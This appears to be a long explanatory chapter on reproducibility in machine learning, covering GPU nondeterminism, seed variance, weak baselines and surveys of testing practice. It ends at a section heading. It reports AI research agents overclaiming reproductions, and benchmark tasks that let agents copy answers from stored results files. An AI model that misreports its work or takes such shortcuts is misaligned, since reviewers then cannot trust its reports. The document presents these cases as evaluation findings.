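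A language model can give different answers to the same request because the server processes requests from several users together, and the size of the batch depends on traffic. To keep the GPU busy, the software divides its sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. Many engineers blamed parallel threads that finish in a random order, but the operations that language models normally use to produce an answer do not have this problem, and repeating exactly the same batch of requests gives exactly the same result.

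When Thinking Machines used operations that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, these operations raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports slowdowns of mostly 25% to 45% for a similar system. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model whose training and inference software both keep the order of addition the same across batch sizes, with little loss of speed.

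Repeating a run exactly also requires control over the hardware and software. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), repeated runs matched when the GPU model, the software versions, the number format and the division of work among GPUs all stayed the same. Someone who uses a hosted model usually controls none of these. An agent that uses such a model to label reviews or grade answers should save all the responses, because it may not be able to reproduce them.

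Small rounding differences can matter in reinforcement learning, because one program usually generates the answers and another trains the model on them. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so the answers are sampled from slightly different probabilities than the training program computes. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, training without a correction for this mismatch collapsed partway through. Training was smooth with a standard correction, or when both programs computed identical numbers.

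At temperatures above zero, random sampling adds more variation. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined difficulty labels for training problems, each based on 32 sampled answers. Testing the same model twice produced about 81% as much disagreement in the labels as testing two models trained with different seeds. A researcher should therefore test one model twice before attributing a difference to training.

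### Testing a program for determinism

A program is deterministic if it gives exactly the same result every time on the same machine with the same inputs. An engineer can test this as follows:

1. Run the program twice with the same seeds, data, software versions and machine. A few hundred steps are often enough.
2. In both runs, save hashes of the starting weights, the example numbers in every batch, the weights at regular intervals and the predictions on a fixed set of inputs.
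3. Compare the two records and find the earliest difference.
4. Remove its cause, or decide how large a difference to accept.

The earliest difference narrows down the cause:

| First difference | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | A random number generator without a fixed seed |
| Order of the examples | Unseeded shuffling or parallel data loading |
| Weights after a step, although the data match | Additions in varying order, a different library algorithm or unseeded dropout |
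| Predictions, although the final weights match | Random behavior or a different batch size in the evaluation |

If the weights match at step 100 and differ at step 200, the engineer can restart both runs from step 100 and save a hash of the weights after every step. The engineer can then compare each layer's output at the first step where the hashes differ to find the operation responsible.

*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that when the same language model processed the same text twice, its outputs were identical at only 30% of positions, and PyTorch's deterministic mode did not help. The cause was one cuDNN routine for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Switching off that routine made the outputs match at every position and did not slow the program.

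A third run with a different seed is also worthwhile. It should change the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the order stays the same, the seed is not reaching the shuffling code, as happened in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*.

Deterministic training used to be much slower for some networks. Zhuang and colleagues found that it raised GPU time by 1% for one common image network and by 85% for another on the same GPU. In the worst case, on an older GPU, training took about 7.5 times as long as normal. The paper's abstract reports this as an overhead of 746%, but that figure includes the normal training time. A targeted fix can add much less overhead than a global setting. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports an overhead of about 1% from replacing one nondeterministic operation, compared with 20% to 30% for PyTorch's global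 determinism setting. When each model was trained twice with this fix, the hashes of all the weights matched.

### Exact equality or a tolerance

Exact equality is the right standard when the machine, software and inputs are the same and every operation is supposed to be deterministic. Any difference then means something is still uncontrolled, so the engineer does not have to judge whether the difference is large enough to matter.

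Two correct programs will usually round differently if they use different GPUs or library versions, so an engineer comparing them needs a tolerance. The best time to compare them is after a single step, with a tolerance based on measured rounding error, as TTrace does. After thousands of steps, a harmless difference in the last digit may have grown as large as the effect of a bug, so it makes more sense to compare average scores over several runs of each program.

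Repeated runs can also show how much variation to allow. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), reruns with the same seed differed in loss by up to about 0.02, because the GPU added numbers in varying order. A difference of 0.01 after a change to that code would therefore not be evidence of a bug.

With enough work, training can give exactly the same results on different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues wrote their own versions of the necessary operations, with a fixed order for every sum, and trained a language model with them. They published the data, the code and a saved copy of the model every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a single training step on an ordinary GPU, CPU or Apple computer and check that the result matches exactly. Such checks could show that the published model came from the stated data and training recipe, which an ordinary release of data and code cannot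 prove.

### Repeatable but lucky

A repeatable run can still have an unusually good score. A fixed seed selects one of many possible outcomes and reproduces it every time. Suppose an agent trains the same classifier with 20 seeds and reports only the best score. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the best will be about 1.7 points above the average. A reviewer who reruns the program with the reported seed will get exactly the same score, and all the hashes will match.

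Using the same seed for both methods does not solve this problem. In the review example, the filter changes the training data, so the two runs soon have different weights. Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment shows that even a much smaller change can lead to a different outcome. Seed 42 may happen to produce an unusually poor result for the baseline and an unusually good one for the filtered classifier.

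Determinism testing also cannot detect a bug that happens the same way every time, such as loading code that swaps two labels.

### The two-point gain in the review example

The agent ran each method once, and repeated runs of either have a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If the runs are independent, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of

√(0.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.27 points.

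The two-point gap is therefore about 1.6 standard deviations. If filtering had no effect and the scores followed a bell curve, a gap of at least two points in either direction would appear about 12% of the time, and one favoring filtering about 6% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it could easily be due to chance.

With five runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to

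0.9 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.57 points.

If the average gap were still two points, it would be about 3.5 standard deviations, which would rarely happen by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would be about 0.7 to 3.3 points, allowing for the agent having to estimate the 0.9 from the same ten runs. If the gap shrank to half a point, the ten runs would give no clear evidence that the filter helps.

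Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for planning the number of runs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level, each method needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. For the review example, this gives five runs per method for a gain of two points and 17 for a gain of one point.

These calculations cover only variation in training, but the choice of test reviews also introduces error. With 2,000 reviews, an accuracy of 86% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, because a different random sample would contain slightly easier or harder reviews. Both classifiers are tested on the same reviews, so the error in their difference depends on the reviews that only one of them gets right. Suppose there are 240 of these, 140 that only the filtered classifier gets right and 100 that only the baseline does. The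 standard error of the difference is then √240 / 2,000, or about 0.77 points, and the two-point gap is 2.6 standard errors.

The agent could correctly report this as statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.01. But the test compares only the two classifiers the agent happened to train. The result is good evidence that this filtered classifier would beat this baseline on more reviews from the same source. The test does not account for the possibility that another run of each method would reverse the order.

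Repeated training, in turn, does not measure sampling error, because all ten runs would use the same 2,000 reviews. If these happened to suit the filter, they could favor it every time. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) therefore warns against reading the variation between seeds as a confidence interval for a benchmark score. The agent needs more test reviews to reduce the sampling error. With 8,000 reviews and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error of 0.77 points would fall by half.

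## Reproducing published baselines

More runs and more test reviews would give a more precise estimate of the gap between the agent's two classifiers, but a new method can still score higher because the baseline is worse than it should be. If the baseline is a published method, a reviewer can rerun it and check whether it reaches its published score before trusting any gain over it. The simpler-model test in Google's rubric has a similar purpose.

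### Seven neural recommenders against simple methods

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined neural networks that recommend items such as films or scientific articles. They searched the 2015 to 2018 proceedings of four conference series for long papers that used deep learning to produce ranked lists of recommendations, and found 18. When a paper's code or data were not public, they wrote to all its authors and waited 30 days for a reply. They counted a paper as reproducible if its code worked with minimal changes and at least one of its datasets was available, along with the original training and test split or enough information to recreate it. Only seven of the 18 papers met these criteria.

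The researchers then compared these seven neural methods with much simpler ones, using each paper's own evaluation procedure where it was sound. One recommends the most popular items to everyone. Nearest-neighbor methods recommend items similar to those a user already liked, or items that similar users liked. For each simple method and dataset, an automatic search tried 35 combinations of settings. The neural methods kept the settings their authors had reported as best.

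The table gives one result for each neural method:

| Neural method | Dataset and measure | Neural method's score | Best simple method's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | CiteULike-a, hit rate in the top 5 | 80.7% | 82.3% |
| MCRec | MovieLens 100K, precision in the top 10 | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| CVAE | CiteULike-a, recall in the top 50 | 7.7% | 18.4% |
| CDL | CiteULike-a, recall in the top 50 | 5.4% | 21.4% |
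| NeuMF | Pinterest, hit rate in the top 5 | 70.2% | 71.1% |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens 1M, recall in the top 20 | 18.4% | 29.1% |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall in the top 20 | 26.3% | 22.0% |

Six of the seven models often did worse than simple methods. Mult-VAE, the exception, beat them by 10% to 20%, but a well-tuned linear model called SLIM matched it on some measures. NeuMF clearly beat the simple methods on MovieLens 1M but did worse than SLIM on the same dataset. On a third dataset used to test CMN, recommending the most popular items to everyone gave a hit rate of 54.3%, compared with 42.0% for CMN.

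The table shows the best of several simple methods, which slightly favors them. The researchers thought repeated runs probably vary little, but they did not measure this for every method, so NeuMF's deficit of 0.8 points on Pinterest could be chance. The deficits of CVAE, CDL and SpectralCF are far too large to be chance. A later study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), reports that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

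### How a baseline ends up too weak

Poor tuning is a common cause. CMN's authors had included a nearest-neighbor method in their comparison, but without a setting called the shrink term, h. The method measures the similarity of items i and j as

s_ij = (r_i · r_j) / (‖r_i‖ ‖r_j‖ + h),

where r_i records which users chose item i. Suppose the same person, and nobody else, watched two obscure films. With h = 0 their similarity is 1, the maximum, while two popular films with 100 viewers each, 80 of them shared, get only 0.8. With h = 10 the obscure pair falls to 0.09 and the popular pair to 0.73, which is much more sensible. Someone who never adjusts h may be comparing a new method with a needlessly bad version of an old one.

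Unequal tuning has also exaggerated the benefits of new optimizers. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for training language models, and many papers claimed that an alternative was 1.4 to 2 times as fast. When Wen and Hall (2025) carefully tuned AdamW and the alternatives in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, the fastest alternatives were 1.4 times as fast for models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Two optimizers could also switch rank before the end of training, so a comparison that stops halfway can misidentify the better one.

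For language models, the prompt or the scoring program can make a baseline look weaker than it is. Suppose a model correctly writes "The answer is 12", but the scoring program accepts only a number in a box. Training the model to put its answers in a box will raise its score without improving its mathematics.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the baseline scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, where the baseline is the same model before training. Most of the papers reported much lower baseline scores than those from official or standardized evaluations. Likely reasons included the prompt format, the answer parser, the temperature, the limit on output length and a lack of worked examples in the prompt. In several cases the trained model scored below the properly evaluated baseline.

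One of the seven papers reported that training a Qwen model with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of math problems, by 21.4 points. The paper gave the starting accuracy as about 49%, but a standardized evaluation in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found 64.3%. With that baseline, the gain would be only about six points. But a better evaluation might also have raised the trained model's score. Outside researchers could not check this without the trained weights, so the true gain is unknown.

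*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) briefly trained base models to familiarize them with each task. This substantially narrowed the performance gap between them and versions that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning.

Sometimes the baseline is an outdated or inefficient method. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed machine learning methods for solving equations that describe fluids. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some chose a slow numerical method when much faster ones existed. Others compared a fast, approximate neural network with a slow, highly accurate solver. Such a solver can also run quickly on a coarser grid, with less accurate results, so a fair comparison needs equal accuracy or equal running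 time.

McGreivy and Hakim used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten of the papers. In seven, the standard method then performed better. One neural method went from 24 times faster than its baseline to 10 times slower, and another went from 1,000 times faster to seven times faster. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simpler problems, so the seven-in-ten rate may not hold for the whole field.

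A weak baseline can spread from one paper to the next. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that several newer papers used NeuMF as their state-of-the-art baseline. Simple methods do better than NeuMF on the Pinterest dataset, so beating it there would prove little.

The way a dataset is split into training and test sets can distort a comparison. SpectralCF beat every simple method by a huge margin on its published split, but popular items dominated that test set far more than they would in a random split. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data at random, as the SpectralCF paper described, SpectralCF did slightly worse than recommending the most popular items.

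Finally, a bug can lower a baseline's score. In the review example, the baseline could score several points lower if the optimizer never updates the classifier's last layers.

### A procedure for rerunning a baseline

1. Write down the published score, the measure, the dataset version, the split and the number of runs behind the score.
2. Choose a tolerance before running anything.
3. Run the original authors' code with their settings. If there is no code, check each rebuilt part against some number in the paper before starting a long run.
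4. Record every difference from the published setup, including software versions. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for AI agents, requires them to log their work as they go.
5. If the score is outside the tolerance, remove the differences one at a time, using the validation set to judge the effect.
6. Give the baseline and the new method equal tuning budgets, then compare them in fresh runs on the test set.

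The tolerance should reflect the variation between runs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, n the number of new runs and m the number behind the published score, a reasonable limit on the difference between the averages is

t = 2σ × √(1/n + 1/m).

Two correct setups will differ by more than this only about 5% of the time. The formula applies when both scores come from the same test set. If they come from different samples of reviews, the sampling error of each score must be added.

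An equal budget means the same number of trials, or the same amount of compute if one method is much slower. Suppose the agent tried four filter strengths with three learning rates each, and chose the best of the 12 combinations on the validation set. The baseline has no filter to adjust, but it should still get 12 trials, perhaps with different learning rates and training lengths.

A baseline can reach the published score and still be wrong, because the effects of a bug and of leaked test reviews can cancel out. The engineer should therefore have a reason for each change rather than stop at the first one that reproduces the score.

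### The baseline in the review example

The agent's baseline scores 84.0%, three points below the 87.0% published for the same method. With the filter, the classifier reaches 86.0%, still a point below the published baseline. Someone who ran the published method properly might get a better classifier without the filter.

Suppose the published figure is an average of five runs on the same 2,000 test reviews. For the agent's single run, the tolerance is

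2 × 0.9 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 2.0 points,

so the baseline fails the check. If the published figure came from a different sample of 2,000 reviews, the tolerance would grow to about 3.0 points, and the result would be at the limit. The reviewer therefore needs to find out which test set the published figure came from.

A looser tolerance would hide the problem. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reproducing papers, accepts a score within 5% of the published value when the paper states no tolerance. For a published value of 87.0%, a score as low as about 82.7% would pass. This may be adequate for judging whether a paper's main result broadly holds, but the allowed error is more than twice the gain the agent claims.

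The record of differences might look like this:

| | Published baseline | Agent's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Test reviews | 2,000 | The same 2,000 |
| Passes through the training data | 4 | 2 |
| Settings tried | 12 | 1 (12 for the filtered classifier) |
| Longest text the classifier reads | 256 words | 128 words |
| Runs behind the score | 5 | 1 |

The reviewer asks the agent to restore the published settings, give both methods 12 trials and then train each five times with new seeds. The tolerance for the new baseline average is about 1.1 points. Three possible outcomes lead to different conclusions:

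| Baseline average | Filtered average | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 86.8% | 86.9% | The baseline reaches its published score, and the filter has no visible benefit |
| 86.8% | 88.8% | The baseline reaches its published score, and the gain remains |
| 84.1% | 86.1% | The baseline still falls short, so the gain holds only against this weaker version |

The first outcome is plausible because a filter can compensate for poor training. For instance, a badly chosen learning rate may make the classifier more sensitive to wrong labels, so removing some of them helps more than it would with a well-chosen rate. But the second outcome shows that the low baseline alone does not refute the agent's claim.

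### When the published score may be wrong

The agent could reply that 84.0% is the correct score and the published 87.0% is too high, as published scores sometimes are. The code for MCRec and NeuMF used test results to choose which point in training to report, which tends to inflate the score. A correct rerun that uses the validation set to make this choice may therefore score below the published figure.

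In other cases, nobody can reproduce the score because the paper leaves something out. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, used an AI agent to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agent found the code behind every result it traced for only eight of the 87 papers that had released code. Across those 87, it reported a median of seven discrepancies per paper. Machine learning researchers checked 120 of its findings and judged 1.7% to be incorrect.

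Releasing complete code and data does not always make a paper's results reproducible. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites an attempt to reproduce eight language-processing papers that had released both. The attempt succeeded for two of them.

If the original authors released their code and a trained model, the reviewer can narrow down the cause with two tests:

| Test | If the score is near 87% | If the score is near 84% |
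|---|---|---|
| Score the authors' trained model with the agent's evaluation code | The agent's training is the likely cause | The evaluation code or the test data probably differ |
| Train a new model with the authors' code and settings | The agent's training code or settings differ | The published score may be wrong, lucky or dependent on something unreleased |

If neither test is conclusive, the reviewer should write to the authors, set a deadline for a reply and look for other attempts to reproduce the score. The agent's report should then give both the published and rerun scores and limit its claim, for example to "a two-point gain over our rerun of the baseline, which scored three points below its published result." It should not claim to improve on the published method. A second strong baseline, preferably one that reaches its published score on the same data, would make the claim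 more convincing.

The reviewer should also be slow to call the published score false. In 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers accepted at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 23% of the papers had at least one claim that a team falsified or contested. But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and later review showed that some of the falsifications were wrong.

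### How often AI agents reproduce published scores

Agents have become very good at rerunning complete code. In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent gets a paper's code and data and must install the software, run the experiments and answer questions about the results. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.6% of these tasks and GPT-5 solved 26.7%. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the best agent had solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and several others had solved 38.

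Better models explain only part of this rise. GPT-5 solved 84.6% of the corrected tasks when it was given different software for running commands and managing its work. The original benchmark also had 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as copying the answer from an old results file. A reviewer who asks an agent to rerun a baseline should therefore delete any stored results first.

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomized experiment with people. Those who worked with an agent reproduced results about twice as fast as those who worked alone. A fifth of the attempts by people working alone hit the three-hour limit.

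Success is much less common when papers are not selected for having code that already works. RECLAIM tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference:

| What the paper's authors released | Best agent's success rate | All four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% | 23% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% | 22% |
| Data, but no code | 15% | 10% |

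Failed attempts used only 29% of their allotted computing time on average, so the agents were not short of it. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 attempts, was to rebuild a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Another 76 attempts ran the right experiment but missed the target score. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reruns for comparison, so they could not tell whether these misses were due to the agent, chance or the paper.

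They also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so the strongest agents of 2026 may do better. But full reproduction was still rare in a test that included frontier agents. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agent configurations 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best configuration earned 59% of the available partial credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks. The agents did worst at checking the results.

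Training models to replicate papers may make them better at it. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model this way, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks outside its training data. An automatic judge supplied the training reward, so the result depends partly on how accurately that judge scores replications.

One failed attempt by an agent to reach a published score is weak evidence that the score is wrong. In RECLAIM, even the best agent failed on 59% of the first group of papers, for which people had verified that the necessary code, data and weights were available.

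An agent's report of success needs checking too. The four agents in RECLAIM claimed 128 reproductions, but a separate model that examined their logs and outputs confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and had 10 confirmed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when 27 were confirmed.

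## Which tests machine learning teams use

Rerunning a baseline can take days, and even quick checks only help if teams run them. Researchers have studied which checks people run by asking them and by counting test files in public code. In an early example of the first approach, Google interviewed 36 teams, but the interviews covered only one company.

### Who answered

Most of these studies started with people the researchers could easily reach. For *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), Amershi, Begel and colleagues interviewed 14 mostly senior engineers at Microsoft, then sent a survey to 4,195 members of the company's internal AI mailing lists, of whom about 13% replied. For *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020), Serban, van der Blom and colleagues advertised their survey openly and asked people who had written about good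 practice to pass it on. Teams that read about good practice may well test more than the average team.

Two interview studies cover live systems. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed people who apply AI in areas such as health and road safety, where errors can hurt someone. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed engineers responsible for models in products.

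Two newer studies concern language models. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who build products on these models. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) asked scientists who program to describe one task they had given an AI tool and how they had judged the result.

| Study | Date of the answers | Who answered | Recruitment |
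|---|---|---|---|
| Amershi and colleagues | By 2019 | 551 Microsoft employees, plus the 14 interviews | Internal mailing lists, and referrals for the interviews |
| Serban and colleagues | By 2020 | 313 members of machine learning teams | Contacts, social media, meetup groups |
| Sambasivan and colleagues | May to July 2020 | 53 practitioners in India, the US and Africa | Developer communities, contacts, referrals |
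| Shankar, Garcia and colleagues | 2021 to 2022 | 18 machine learning engineers | Contacts, then open calls online |
| Van der Maden and colleagues | February to May 2025 | 19 people building on language models | Contacts, social media, conferences |
| O'Brien and colleagues | July to August 2025 | 506 researchers, nearly all in the US | Mailing lists, online communities |

None of these is a random sample. Even the newest answers are more than a year old, and they come from people who mostly worked without agents. Of the 506 researchers, 62% mainly used ChatGPT, and only 15 named Claude Code or Cursor, two tools in which an agent can edit and run code.

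### What people say they do

Serban and colleagues compiled 29 engineering practices and asked whether each team had adopted them not at all, partially, mostly or completely. Everyone answered the same kind of question about every practice, so the ranks are comparable:

| Practice | Rank among 29 |
|---|---|
| Express the training objective as a metric that is easy to measure | 1 |
| Keep versions of data, models, settings and training scripts | 3 |
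| Measure model quality continuously | 4 |
| Check for skew between models | 17 |
| Check that input data are complete, balanced and well distributed | 18 |
| Have colleagues review training scripts | 20 |
| Run sanity checks on all external data | 22 |
| Test all feature code | 23 |
| Run automated regression tests, which check that old behavior still works | 27 |

Teams are much more likely to measure a model's score than to test the data and code behind it. They can therefore miss faults that don't show up in the score, such as labels that are wrong in the same way in every file.

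A check's rank doesn't show how many teams run it, and the adoption rate depends on which answers count as adoption. For sanity checks on external data, 10% of respondents answered "completely", 34% at least "mostly", and 66% at least "partially".

O'Brien and colleagues asked about habits as well as about a single task. Among their researchers, 28.7% regularly used unit tests, 17.6% used regression tests and 33.6% used code review. When they described how they had checked one piece of AI output, the answers were much more informal:

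- 52.8% ran the code.
- 22.5% inspected its output.
- 19.4% read the code.
- 2.8% used a test suite.
- 2.0% asked a colleague or another expert.

The 28.7% figure describes people's usual practice, while the 2.8% figure describes one remembered task, which may have been as small as coloring the bars of a chart, so the gap between them shouldn't be read as the effect of AI on testing. O'Brien and colleagues also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant a test suite, so they may have misclassified some real tests.

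People tended to be more confident in their own evaluations when they trusted the tool more and when they thought they could do the task well alone. Their confidence had no reliable connection to the evaluation methods they reported using.

Teams that build on language models also rely heavily on human judgment. Of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 12 began with "vibe checks", informal trials to get a sense of what the system does. Seventeen collected user feedback and 15 worked with subject experts. Thirteen had tried automated tests, but only three used a language model to grade the product's answers. One participant called public benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his own product.

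Van der Maden and colleagues also cite a study by Nahar and colleagues at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Teams in that study spent 76.6% of their evaluation effort on manual testing, and 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. The 36.3% is close to the figures for sanity checks (34%) and unit tests (28.7%) only by coincidence, because it concerns judging a whole product, while sanity checks examine incoming data and unit tests are short programs that check a piece of code.

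### What public code shows

*Beyond Accuracy: An Empirical Study on Unit Testing in Open-source Deep Learning Projects* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined 9,129 TensorFlow projects from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to their software. Only 31.5% contained a Python file with "test" in its name or path. In a sample of 363 projects with such a file, 56% had tests linked to fewer than 30% of their files.

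Even 31.5% may be too high, because the search would have counted files called `test.py`, which in machine learning often just measure a trained model on the test set. The study's list of testing frameworks also suggests an overcount. NumPy comes first, in 77.6% of the projects with test files, but it is an arithmetic library that many training and evaluation scripts import anyway. The dedicated testing frameworks unittest and pytest appear in 15.3% and 9.9%.

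Most of the test files covered utility functions or network layers. Developers rarely tested optimizers and loss functions, perhaps because these usually come from an established library. But a correct optimizer can still receive the wrong list of weights, as in the review example, and a test of the library would not detect this mistake.

*Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* (2024) cites a much higher figure from a study by Santos, in which 65.19% of Python machine learning projects used at least one testing library. Santos looked at different projects and counted libraries instead of file names, so the two percentages do not show whether testing has become more or less common.

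The repositories also can't show whether people exaggerate in surveys, because the code comes from people other than the survey respondents. Public research code doesn't include tests that researchers never uploaded, and most company code is private.

### Why teams skip tests

**Some engineers ignore most alerts.** According to Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, one engineer typically ignored most alerts and said that about 90% needed no immediate action. Engineers at Meta had silenced theirs for similar reasons. Another engineer explained that computing a metric is easy, but nobody knows at what value it should raise an alarm. Shankar and Parameswaran (2022) write in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* that libraries for data checks offer no guidance on which checks to write, and that a model can get worse while every check passes.

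Teams that build on language models may not be able to fix the problem after a failed test either. Van der Maden and colleagues found teams that had plenty of results but could not tell whether the fault was in the prompt, the search for relevant documents or the model.

Checks can be left without an owner when staff leave. Five of the 18 engineers in the Shankar and Garcia study described trouble after staff left. If the person who set the limits for each feature is gone, a colleague who gets an alert cannot know why the limit was set. Giving every feature an owner and documenting its rationale was the least adopted of the 29 practices in the Serban survey.

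Incentives make this worse. Practitioners told Sambasivan and colleagues that work on data earned little recognition compared with work on models. The researchers also studied "data cascades", in which an early problem with the data causes growing trouble later. In one cascade, models trained on clean images failed to detect eye disease in images with small specks of dust. Some cascades took two or three years to appear, and by then the people who collected the data may have moved on. Of the 53 practitioners interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade. The interviews were about data problems in unusually difficult settings, so this share is a poor estimate for machine learning in general.

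**There is often no expected answer.** *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?* (Wan, Xia and colleagues, 2019) combined 14 interviews with a survey of 342 people in 26 countries. According to Serban and colleagues, one of its conclusions is that testing is hard because there is often no oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an output is correct, and because the same program can behave differently each time. People sometimes disagree about whether they have seen a fault. A person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues had watched users try a voice interface. When it did something only roughly related to a request, the engineers present called it a bug, but the user was delighted.

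Tests slow model developers down. An engineer at a cloud company used to hear complaints that these developers ignored good engineering, but came to think that laziness was the wrong explanation. The engineer said strict engineering is "contradictory to the agility of analysis and exploration". Developers who expect to discard most of their ideas have little reason to write tests for all of them.

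Research organizations adopted fewer practices overall than technology companies in the Serban survey, but the two groups had similar adoption rates for practices unrelated to deployment. Research teams may therefore not be as careless as the overall figures suggest.

### Why teams keep them

In the interviews, the most concrete reason for adding a test was a past failure. Ten of the 18 engineers had a process for turning failures in live use into new validation data. At one small company, every failed prediction went into a queue, three people read through it once a week, and analysts then collected similar examples. The company tested the next version of the model on the cases the previous version had got wrong.

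Failures also change how people read code. In one case, someone had swapped two variables in the code that altered training examples. Training accuracy was high, and a colleague found the mistake only by reading the change closely. Four of the engineers mentioned flipped labels, a kind of fault that the loading code in the review example could also introduce.

Other tests take little effort because tools supply them. Python's standard testing framework has 33 kinds of assertion, according to Wang and colleagues, while TensorFlow has 87, including one that checks whether two arrays agree within a tolerance. Developers in their sample used 79% of these. Canary releases also caught on at Google because tools made them easy to use.

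Contributors may also write tests because other people expect them. Some maintainers ask for a test before they accept a change. In the public projects, maintainers accepted 82.8% of proposed changes that came with tests and 74.4% of those without. Careful contributors probably write both better code and more tests, so the tests alone may not explain the difference.

### When an agent writes the tests

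None of these studies measured teams whose agents write and run the tests, so the effect on each reason can only be inferred. Only nine of the 506 researchers had used AI to validate existing code, for instance by generating tests. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) argues that the bottleneck appears to be moving from writing code to verifying it. The argument, which is about the physical sciences, is plausible but not supported by measurements.

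The effort of writing tests should matter much less when an agent writes them. An agent could write the duplicate check, the key-join and the optimizer check for the review example in minutes, and run them while it works on something else. This also weakens the objection that tests slow down exploration. But using an agent doesn't reduce the computing needed for tests that require training, such as five runs of each method.

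An agent can easily write a test for the share of neutral reviews, but if it takes the expected share from the loaded data, the test will pass despite the loading error, as would a check against a schema inferred from that data. The agent can look for the right share in the original files or the documentation, but a reader then has to check that research too.

Tests that are easy to add could make the problem with alerts worse. If a researcher has 30 checks, each of which raises a false alarm in 1% of runs, and the agent runs 20 experiments a week, the researcher will get about six false alarms a week. At ten minutes each, investigating them takes an hour. With 300 such checks, it takes ten hours, and the researcher will probably start ignoring the alarms, as the engineers did.

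The agent could read the alerts too, and a capable one might dismiss most false alarms correctly, but it may be judging evidence against its own result. One company was building a model that decided whether to show an alert based on how often engineers had acted on that type before. But if engineers had wrongly ignored a type of alert for months, such a model would learn to hide it.

Agents may make ownership of the checks partly easier, because an agent can record the reason for each limit when it sets it, which busy engineers seldom do, and the note remains after everyone has left. But someone still has to decide whether a violated limit matters, and for a single experiment that is whoever puts their name to the claim. With an hour, that person would probably do better to choose five checks that could overturn the two-point gain and read their results in full than to skim the output of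 300.

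## Audits of results produced by AI research agents

Several audits have counted the mistakes that AI research agents make, which helps reviewers with little time decide what to check. The most detailed, *Beyond fabrication* (October 2026), re-examined 135 papers from a public benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to the same 15 studies, in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. The benchmark's judge, the language model GPT-6 Astra, had already checked each paper and its files against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the criteria on research integrity.

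### Real numbers from the wrong place

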